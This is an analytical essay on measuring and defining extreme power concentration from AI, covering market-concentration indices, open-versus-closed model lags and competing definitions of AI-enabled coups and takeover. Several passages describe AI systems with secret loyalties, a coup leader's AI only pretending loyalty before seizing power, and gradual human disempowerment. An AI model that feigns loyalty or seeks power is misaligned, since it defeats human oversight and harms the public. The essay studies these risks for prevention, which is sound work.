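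The choice of geographic area can reverse the trend in measured concentration. If ten towns of equal size each have one independent bakery, the HHI for bread is 10,000 in each town but 1,000 nationally. If a chain then opens a shop in every town and takes half the customers, the HHI falls to 5,000 in each town and rises to 2,750 nationally. Something like this may have happened in the United States. Akimitsu cites a finding by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues that national concentration rose there from 1990 to 2014 while local concentration fell. Bread buyers benefit from the chain's arrival, but a flour mill that supplies all ten towns may now depend on one customer for half its sales.

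The stage of production matters in the same way. China has 32 per cent of the world's graphite reserves, mines 78 per cent of the graphite and processes 93 per cent of it. The HHI for countries is 1,833 for reserves, 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. The processing figure is more useful to a manufacturer that needs processed graphite next month, and the reserves figure to a government planning for the next twenty years, which could build processing plants in that time.

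### Why a high share may not bring market power

Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing too many customers. The economist Carl Shapiro argues, and Akimitsu agrees, that concentration does not reliably measure market power. A company may have a large market share because its products are cheaper or better, and it will lose that share if it raises its prices and new competitors can enter easily. A powerful buyer can also limit a dominant seller's power.

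Akimitsu replies that steps such as advanced packaging have few or no substitutes, so a high index there indicates a real bottleneck. This addresses the possibility that customers could switch to something else, but not the power of large buyers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, so its market scores 10,000. But it sells them to only a handful of chipmakers, and losing one big customer would hurt it badly. ASML's position is strong, but a monopolist with a million small customers would get the same score, even though it would have no reason to fear any of them.

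### How far ahead the leaders are

A company could have a modest market share and still be the only one with a far more capable AI system. For this reason, several groups estimate how long capabilities take to spread beyond the leading developers. They compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer or its partners.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days it took open-weight models to match scores that closed ones had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research organisation Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its capabilities index, which combines many tests. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a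 lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

The choice of test can double the measured gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. On cyberattack tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, roughly matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks.

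All these lags are short compared with the years it takes to build a chip factory or a power line. Someone who wants last summer's best AI pays only to run it, but running a large workforce of AI agents still requires obtaining a lot of compute.

The gap in capability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. A four-month lag equals 4 points if the best models improve by 1 point a month, but 12 points if they improve by 3. The estimates also leave out unreleased models that developers use internally, so the leaders' real advantage is probably larger. The lag also doesn't measure how many companies are in front, since followers could be four months behind one company or ten.

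### Whether heavy spending buys a lasting lead

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) examine how such gaps change in the long run. They compare a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one that spends the same amount every year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the second developer also improves, but more slowly. The paper calls a metric "meek" if the difference between the two developers' performance on it shrinks to zero over time, and "mighty" if some difference always remains.

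Any metric with an upper limit is meek, because both developers eventually get close to the limit. A metric without a limit is usually mighty, and the exceptions grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

Two developers can converge on one metric while diverging on another. Suppose both start with AI systems that get 16 per cent of steps wrong. The developer that spends more halves its error rate every year, and the other halves its error rate every two years. We can measure the systems by how often they get a single step right, or by the longest task, in steps, that they finish without error half the time.

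| Year | Error rates | Gap in accuracy | Longest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% and 16% | None | 4 and 4 steps |
| 2 | 4% and 8% | 4 points | 17 and 8 steps |
| 4 | 1% and 4% | 3 points | 69 and 17 steps |
| 8 | 0.06% and 1% | 0.9 points | 1,109 and 69 steps |

The big spender's lead in accuracy peaks early and then almost disappears, but its lead in the length of task its system can complete keeps growing. Both measures are valid, and which one matters depends on how the system is used. A programmer who checks every few lines of code will soon see little reason to pay for the better system, while one who wants to hand over a whole project will still want it in year 8.

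The right metric depends on what people would use the capability for. In the paper's example of chess, a budget smartphone can now beat the world champion, so more computing power helps a program against other programs but no longer against people. Some dangerous abilities may be like beating a person at chess. If helping a novice make a weapon requires only a fixed level of skill, cheap models will eventually reach it, and restricting a country's access to chips will only delay this. But where attackers and defenders keep trying to outdo each other, the richer side may stay ahead permanently.

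This suggests that AI could spread some kinds of destructive power widely while only a few rich developers remain able to run the largest projects. That outcome depends on progress in chips and algorithms continuing to reach everyone. If leading companies keep their best methods secret, others may catch up much more slowly.

One developer can win everything even on a meek metric. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a lead of a hundredth of a point is enough to win it. Fogelson and colleagues exclude such contests from their framework because the reward depends on rank rather than performance. They also warn that convergence may take a long time. A developer doesn't need a lasting lead if it can use a temporary one to buy land, win elections or disable its rivals.

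### Force, law and agreement

None of these indices measures coercion. Cen and colleagues also ranked organisations by how close they are to the supplying or buying end of the AI industry. American federal agencies and the US military ranked near the bottom because they mostly buy AI from others, yet they belong to a government that can tax, investigate or arrest the people who run the suppliers. A police force that accounts for 1 per cent of a country's spending on AI might use it to identify everyone who attends a protest, and market shares would not show this. Stead and Hobbs include automated surveillance and enforcement among the ways AI could help a few people control many.

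The indices also don't measure legal limits on what a holder can do. ASML has the whole market for its most advanced machines, but it can't sell them to China without an export licence, which the Dutch government has refused to give. In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the authority to consider stricter rules for the company. The supply-chain study records this decision, but its concentration figures don't account for any regulation.

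Finally, an index assumes that each holder is separate from the others and united internally. If the companies with 40 and 30 per cent of a market secretly agree on prices, they act as one company with 70 per cent. The HHI should then be 5,400, but an analyst who doesn't know about the agreement will still calculate 3,000. Investments among AI companies make it hard to judge which of them act together. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, which helped to found the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, which has promised to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. These companies look like a bloc, although in April 2026 the technology site VentureBeat described the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI as "visibly fraying at the seams".

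Larger groups find it even harder to act together. The 737 shareholders at the top of the world's ownership network could jointly direct most large corporations, but only if they agreed on what to do.

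## Competing definitions of extreme power concentration

An index can show that a few holders have most of something, but no index has a threshold for extreme concentration. Researchers who worry about "extreme power concentration" from AI therefore define it by describing an outcome. These outcomes overlap but differ in who holds the power, what it covers and how long it lasts.

### What the definitions require

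Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours defines extreme power concentration as a situation in which "a small number of people" make every important decision about the future. A note limits the definition to humans and leaves AI systems that gain power for themselves to the organisation's other profiles. The profile doesn't list the important decisions, but Hadshar's examples in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast include foreign policy, investment, which AI systems to build and who gets the benefits.

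Qureshi, who conducted that interview, summarises the outcome as a small elite's de facto control over global political and economic decisions. "De facto" is useful here because Hadshar thinks elections could continue without making much difference. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, political parties choose their candidates with biased AI systems run by large technology companies. The candidates compete to offer the best state handouts, and the voters, who no longer have jobs, elect the most generous. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape what people believe.

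*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the extreme case as a single country, company or person holding almost all global power. This would include a democracy of 300 million people that dominated the world. Hadshar's definition would include that democracy only if a few people controlled it.

Stead and Hobbs start from a definition of power close to Weber's. Concentration is extreme, in their view, when three things happen:

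1. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power.
2. The actor uses it to severely disempower a majority of people.
3. The disempowerment becomes "structurally entrenched", so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Unlike Hadshar's definition, theirs requires the result to last but does not require the actor to control every important decision. It also requires AI to be part of the cause, so a dictator who conquered the world without AI would not qualify.

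*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) concerns a narrower event, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize control of a state. The paper identifies three things that make this more likely. Leaders could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them personally, developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, and a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at tasks such as hacking and weapons design.

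Davidson and his co-authors write that such a seizure would itself be an extreme concentration of power. In Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, who worked on both texts, a successful power grab does not automatically count as one, because no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today. It could be a step on the way, or the last step if power had already become very concentrated. The texts differ over whether to consider power within one country or across the world, since a dictator can have all the power in one country and still have to bargain with two hundred others.

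### Few holders or different holders

People sometimes use "power concentration" for nearly everything that could go wrong with AI. Hadshar tries to clarify the term in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* (2025), a set of working notes that places scenarios on two scales. One runs from humans holding the power to AI systems holding it, and the other from deliberate power-seeking to an outcome that nobody planned.

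Hadshar then distinguishes concentration from what the notes call a power shift. If AI systems take over from people, a few systems might end up with most of the power, which would be concentration. But power could also pass to many AI systems, none of them dominant, and remain about as dispersed as before, though no longer among humans.

A concentration index would not register a shift of power from humans to AI systems. Suppose 1,000 people each direct a thousandth of an economy, so that its HHI is 10 on the 10,000-point scale. If 1,000 independent AI systems replace them on equal terms, the HHI is still 10, although the human share has fallen from 100 per cent to zero. To detect the shift, an analyst has to add up the shares of humans and AI systems separately.

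The scale from deliberate to unplanned is harder to apply. One reader objected that any system that survives has to gain influence over its future, so every route involves power-seeking. Hadshar replied that the useful question is whether some actor is consciously trying to concentrate power. A group of politicians with a ten-year plan to dismantle a democracy would be near the deliberate end, however slowly they moved. Companies that rushed to release extremely persuasive AI because they feared their competitors would be near the unplanned end, even if most people became disoriented within months. Hadshar admits that the distinction is messy and that a better one probably exists.

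The AI industry offers a real example of the unplanned route, in which people acquire power without having set out to. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the head of Anthropic is uneasy about an "overnight" and accidental concentration of power in the industry. This is a much looser use of the term, since outside AI, these companies do not make all the important decisions.

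Hadshar's profile and Stead and Hobbs both allow for power becoming concentrated without anyone planning it, while a coup is deliberate by definition. How power becomes concentrated matters more for prevention than for deciding whether it is concentrated. Auditors who look for secret loyalties in AI systems might expose a plot, but they would find nothing wrong if competition among a dozen honest companies was putting everyone else out of work.

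### The loss of checks and balances

Hadshar's notes came out of exchanges with Nora Ammann, who thinks the main driver of the risk is that existing checks and balances stop working. Hadshar develops this idea, with a warning that Ammann would probably put it differently, and describes three kinds of check:

- Formal checks include laws and elections.
- Checks on hard power exist because many people have some money, some earning power or some military force.
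- Soft checks include access to information, and the fact that the truth is often more convincing than a lie.

These checks are weak in many places, but they restrain people whose abilities are within the human range. A leader with millions of tireless AI workers might overwhelm the checks.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains that the formal checks in a democracy let voters keep a government's goals close to their own by removing governments that pursue other goals. The government can also move voters' goals closer to its own, for instance by restricting speech, and it has an advantage if it can use AI to do this and voters cannot.

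Losing one kind of check makes it easier to lose the others. A court order means little if the government has the only army and controls the news. Soft checks may be the ones to watch first. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power* points out that control of information has played a significant part in past coups and democratic decline. If everyone correctly understood their own interests, a would-be autocrat would struggle to win a referendum or a legislative majority, unless most people really would benefit. A strong enough executive could still act before the public had a chance to stop it.

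Oil states offer some evidence on whether formal checks can survive when the state no longer needs its people's work. In the podcast interview, Hadshar estimates that oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a democracy, and the comparison does not establish why. Its institutions may have been strong enough before the oil money arrived, which would be encouraging for other democracies. Or 30 per cent may be too small a share to undermine democracy, which would be worrying if AI companies came to supply nearly all of a government's revenue. A reader of Hadshar's notes argued that Norway would stay democratic even if resource income rose to 95 per cent of its GDP, but conceded that this was a sample of one.

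Defining extreme power concentration as the loss of checks lets observers notice it early, before someone controls every important decision. But this definition sets no minimum amount of power. A burglar in an empty street is unchecked for a few minutes, so the definition also has to specify how much the unchecked actor could do.

### Four sources of power

The sociologist Michael Mann divided social power by its sources into ideological, economic, military and political power. People can convert one kind into another, as when a rich person pays for an election campaign, but not reliably. For example, a senior tax inspector can investigate a billionaire but may not be rich.

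AI could affect each source of power differently. Income would move from workers to the owners of machines, drones could replace soldiers who might have refused an order, and AI systems could write more of what people read. Political power often follows from the other three, but it can also redistribute them, which makes it a good place to guard against concentration. For example, a legislature can tax the machines and put the drones under several commanders.

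Stead and Hobbs use almost the same four categories, but their wording allows any one to be enough. Hadshar's definition in effect requires all four, because someone without an army or influence over opinion could not make some important decisions. Mann's scheme does not define when concentration is extreme, but it is a useful checklist because an actor who dominates one source of power may still face opposition from people who hold the others.

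### The definitions applied to four cases

Four hypothetical cases can help compare definitions of extreme power concentration. In the first, a company makes the only chip that can run advanced AI, and rivals would need five years to copy it. The company obeys the law and sells to everyone at a posted price. In the second, six people have used AI to design a pathogen that could kill most of humanity. In the third, an elected president commands an automated army that developers have trained to obey the president personally. The president has not yet given an unlawful order. In the fourth, millions of independent AI systems run the farms, banks, factories and government offices. No person can direct them, and each has at most a tiny share of the economy.

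The table applies four definitions of extreme power concentration: control of all important decisions (Hadshar, for 80,000 Hours), lasting disempowerment (Stead and Hobbs), seizure of a state (Davidson et al.), and one based on checks and balances.

| Case | All important decisions | Lasting disempowerment | Seizure of a state | Loss of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole chip supplier | No, it controls one input | No, it has disempowered nobody and rivals can catch up | No | In part, since buyers cannot switch but courts can step in |
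| Pandemic weapon | No, the group can destroy but not govern | No, it creates no lasting order | No, unless a threat brings down a government | Yes, until somebody finds the group |
| President with a loyal army | No, the power covers one country | Not yet, because the president has not used it | Not yet | Yes |
| Economy of AI systems | No, the holders are neither few nor human | No, there is no small group | No | Yes, people have lost theirs |

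#### The chip supplier

The supplier has blocking power because it controls a critical resource, but it has little other power. It could not pass a law or raise an army. Hadshar's definition excludes it because many important decisions do not involve chips.

The company might still come close to meeting Stead and Hobbs's first condition, since they list unequal access to hardware as one way for AI to empower a few. They also describe how a company that controls indispensable infrastructure could dictate terms and resist regulation, though this company has done neither. If it began to demand a veto over its customers' policies, the second condition would become relevant. The third would depend on whether governments could break its position before it used the five years to secure a longer lead.

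*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, offers the most useful test for judging the supplier as it is now. It argues that concentrated power causes the most trouble when people cannot understand a decision, negotiate, change providers or obtain a review. The supplier's customers cannot change providers or negotiate the posted price, but they know the terms, and a court or regulator could review a refusal to sell. Without that review, the company would be far more powerful even if its market share stayed the same.

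#### The pandemic weapon

The six people have enormous destructive power and almost no constructive power. They can settle one extremely important question, whether most people live, but not what the survivors do afterwards. Hadshar's profile treats this danger as separate from concentration. It mentions, as a counterargument to concerns about concentration, that fewer people could misuse such weapons if only one actor had access to the technology.

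Under Stead and Hobbs's definition, killing most of humanity with AI would not count as extreme power concentration. It would severely disempower a majority, nobody could reverse it, and AI would have made it possible. But the killers would not be ruling anyone, so there would be no "self-reinforcing order", which the definition also requires. It seems right to exclude this case because it is a different kind of catastrophe.

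Threats could change this conclusion. If the group could credibly promise to release the pathogen if governments disobeyed and hold it back if they obeyed, it might gain influence over many decisions. But to rule the world by threat, six people would have to know what thousands of officials were doing while staying hidden from all of them. They would soon need a staff or an AI workforce, and their rule would depend on that constructive power.

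#### The president's army

The definitions disagree most in this case. On the checks-and-balances view, the harm occurs as soon as the army obeys the president instead of the law. Davidson and colleagues describe people's reluctance to follow illegal orders as a crucial check throughout history, and this army lacks that reluctance. But they would call this a risk factor, not yet a coup, and no coup happens if the president leaves office at the end of the term.

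Suppose a president uses the army to stay in office after cancelling the next election, in a coup enabled by AI. This would not meet Hadshar's definition of extreme power concentration, because one country does not make all the world's important decisions. However, the profile adds that control of the United States or China could become control of the world if that country also led in AI.

Under Stead and Hobbs's definition, whether a national tyranny counts as extreme power concentration depends on what "a majority of people" means. Their introduction refers to global disempowerment, which suggests that they mean a majority of the world's population. On that reading, a president who disempowers only fellow citizens would not meet the definition, however severe the tyranny, because no country has even a fifth of the world's population. Readers who find this hard to accept could apply the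 definition to one country at a time.

#### The AI economy

The last case is a power shift in Hadshar's sense. Stead and Hobbs's account covers much of it because people's labour is redundant, society depends on AI, and nobody can easily go back. But no single actor or small group has gained the power. AI systems collectively have plenty of constructive power, while humans have little power of any kind.

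This verdict assumes that the systems are independent. A million copies of one model with the same hidden aim might act as a single holder of power. Real AI services are some way from full independence, since *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that three companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. If one of those companies could direct all the copies of its model, the power would have a human holder.

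### Whether power has to be used

Stead and Hobbs's formal definition mentions power "sufficient" to disempower people, which sounds like an ability. Their explanation adds that this power causes harm only when someone exercises it. This requirement is appealing because, without it, a peaceful supplier might look like a tyrant merely for being able to do damage.

Waiting for a visible act of force also delays the verdict on the president until tanks are in the street. By then the soldiers who might have refused orders are gone, and perhaps the judges are too. Similarly, in Hadshar's fictional scenario, the executives of two AI companies could seize control of the council that runs American AI policy by 2035. They don't bother because biased advice from their AI systems already gets them what they want, so investigators waiting for a visible act of force would never see one.

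The ability to decide everything disempowers other people even before anyone uses it. If five people could settle every important question regardless of what anyone else wanted, nobody else could settle any of them. The others might live well, but Hadshar points out that people on generous handouts have no labour to withdraw if the handouts stop, so they depend on the good intentions of whoever pays.

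Dropping the requirement that power be "exercised" would not turn the chip supplier into an extreme case, because it controls too narrow a range of decisions. Considering that range already excludes the cases the requirement was meant to exclude. Using power is still good evidence of having it, but it should not be part of the definition.

### Whether power has to last

Power is entrenched when those who lack it can no longer contest or reverse its distribution. Stead and Hobbs list several ways AI could entrench power. Rulers have always needed generals, officials or directors who could turn against them, and loyal AI systems could replace these people. Citizens could lose the leverage their work gives them, and rivals could lose the ability to catch up. An AI system could pursue the same aims indefinitely, even after a dictator dies or values change. A society could also become unable to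 function without the systems that keep its rulers in place.

Foreign countries are the most likely obstacle to locking in a regime. Davidson and his co-authors note that other countries could stop coup leaders who controlled only one state from locking in their rule, unless those countries had signed a treaty not to interfere and the treaty was itself locked in. Hadshar also worries that a state able to make permanently binding threats could force others to recognise its regime forever.

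Hadshar treats all this as a probable consequence of concentration, not as part of its definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supports this distinction, arguing that concentration alone does not establish that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail.

The case for including entrenchment in the definition is that it distinguishes the permanent tyranny AI might make possible from the kind that has existed for thousands of years. A researcher with limited time has good reason to care most about permanent tyranny.

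A definition that includes entrenchment makes it very hard to tell whether concentration has happened, because nobody knows on the first day after a coup whether the regime will last a year or a thousand. Such a definition also excludes brief regimes, however terrible. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979. If a small group killed the same share of the world's population and fell after four years, it would be odd to say that its power had never been extreme.

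Entrenchment is a matter of degree as well. Suppose a regime has the same chance of falling every year. If that chance is 5 per cent, it has even odds of surviving about 14 years. If AI reduces the chance to 0.1 per cent, it has even odds of surviving nearly 700. Neither regime is strictly irreversible, and any line between them would be arbitrary. It seems better to describe how concentrated power is separately from how likely others are to win it back, so that a forecaster who is wrong about the second doesn't have to revise the first.

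### Whether a number would help

"A small number", "severely" and "all of the important decisions" are vague. Some people who work on the problem worry mainly about a single ruler or a handful of rulers, while others would include hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Setting a threshold would at least require them to state what they mean.

The easiest way to define extreme power concentration is by share of world output. Hadshar's profile considers whether one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world until it had more than 99 per cent of all resources. A country that started with half of world output and grew by 20 per cent a year, while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, would pass 90 per cent in year 15 and 99 per cent after about 30 years. The profile lists several obstacles, including the need to start with more than half and to stop the technology from spreading.

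Even if it happened, power would not become extreme in any particular year. A threshold of 99 per cent might come far too late if the country could already dictate terms at 80 per cent. A country might also meet the threshold while its citizens shared the proceeds and kept control of their government, which Hadshar would not count as extreme power concentration.

Counting how many people would have to refuse in order to stop something is more promising, at least for coups. If an army has 1,000 equal units, each with a human commander, and a coup needs 600 of them, then 401 commanders, or 40 per cent, would have to refuse to take part in order to stop it. If the president replaces 500 of the units with loyal machines, the coup needs only 100 of the others, so 401 of the remaining 500 commanders, or 80 per cent, would have to refuse. Once 600 units are automated, the remaining commanders can't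 stop the coup even if they all refuse.

The check disappears when 60 per cent of the army is automated. It could disappear much sooner if the rest of the army stood aside, as happened in Ghana and Dahomey. If 50 units were enough for a coup, automating 5 per cent of this army would remove the check.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend a limit of this kind, that no one person should control too many autonomous weapons, but they don't give a number. Different officers could control different weapons, or using a large group of weapons could require several people's approval. The right limit would depend on how many weapons a coup needs in a particular country, which is hard to know and would change with technology. A published number might also encourage people to stay just below it. Thresholds therefore seem much more useful as warnings of a specific danger than as a general definition.

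### How much of AI risk the term should cover

"Power concentration" covers most of what people fear from advanced AI if AI systems can count as holders of power and the concentration can be unplanned. It then includes a coup by a few humans, a takeover by AI systems with goals of their own, and a gradual loss of human influence as machines replace people. Hadshar understands the appeal of this broad definition but prefers more specific categories.

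One argument for the broad view is that much the same abilities would help a human dictator and a hostile AI system seize power, and one event could turn into the other. Davidson and his co-authors describe a coup leader whose AI systems only pretend to be loyal. After the coup succeeds, the systems take power for themselves. Hadshar similarly concedes in the profile that there is no clear line between human and AI concentration, and that neither is obviously much worse.

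Some precautions also work against both. An audit that finds hidden aims in an AI system is useful whether a company executive put them there or they arose by accident during training.

Some precautions reduce one danger but worsen another, which is easy to miss when both dangers share a label. AI systems that always did what their operators wanted would not take over by themselves, but a president could use them as perfectly obedient soldiers. Keeping the most capable models from the public would make it harder for a small group to design a pathogen, but it would also put the few people with access further ahead of everyone else. Even when the only concern is people concentrating power, closer government oversight of AI companies might prevent a coup by an executive but make one by an official easier.
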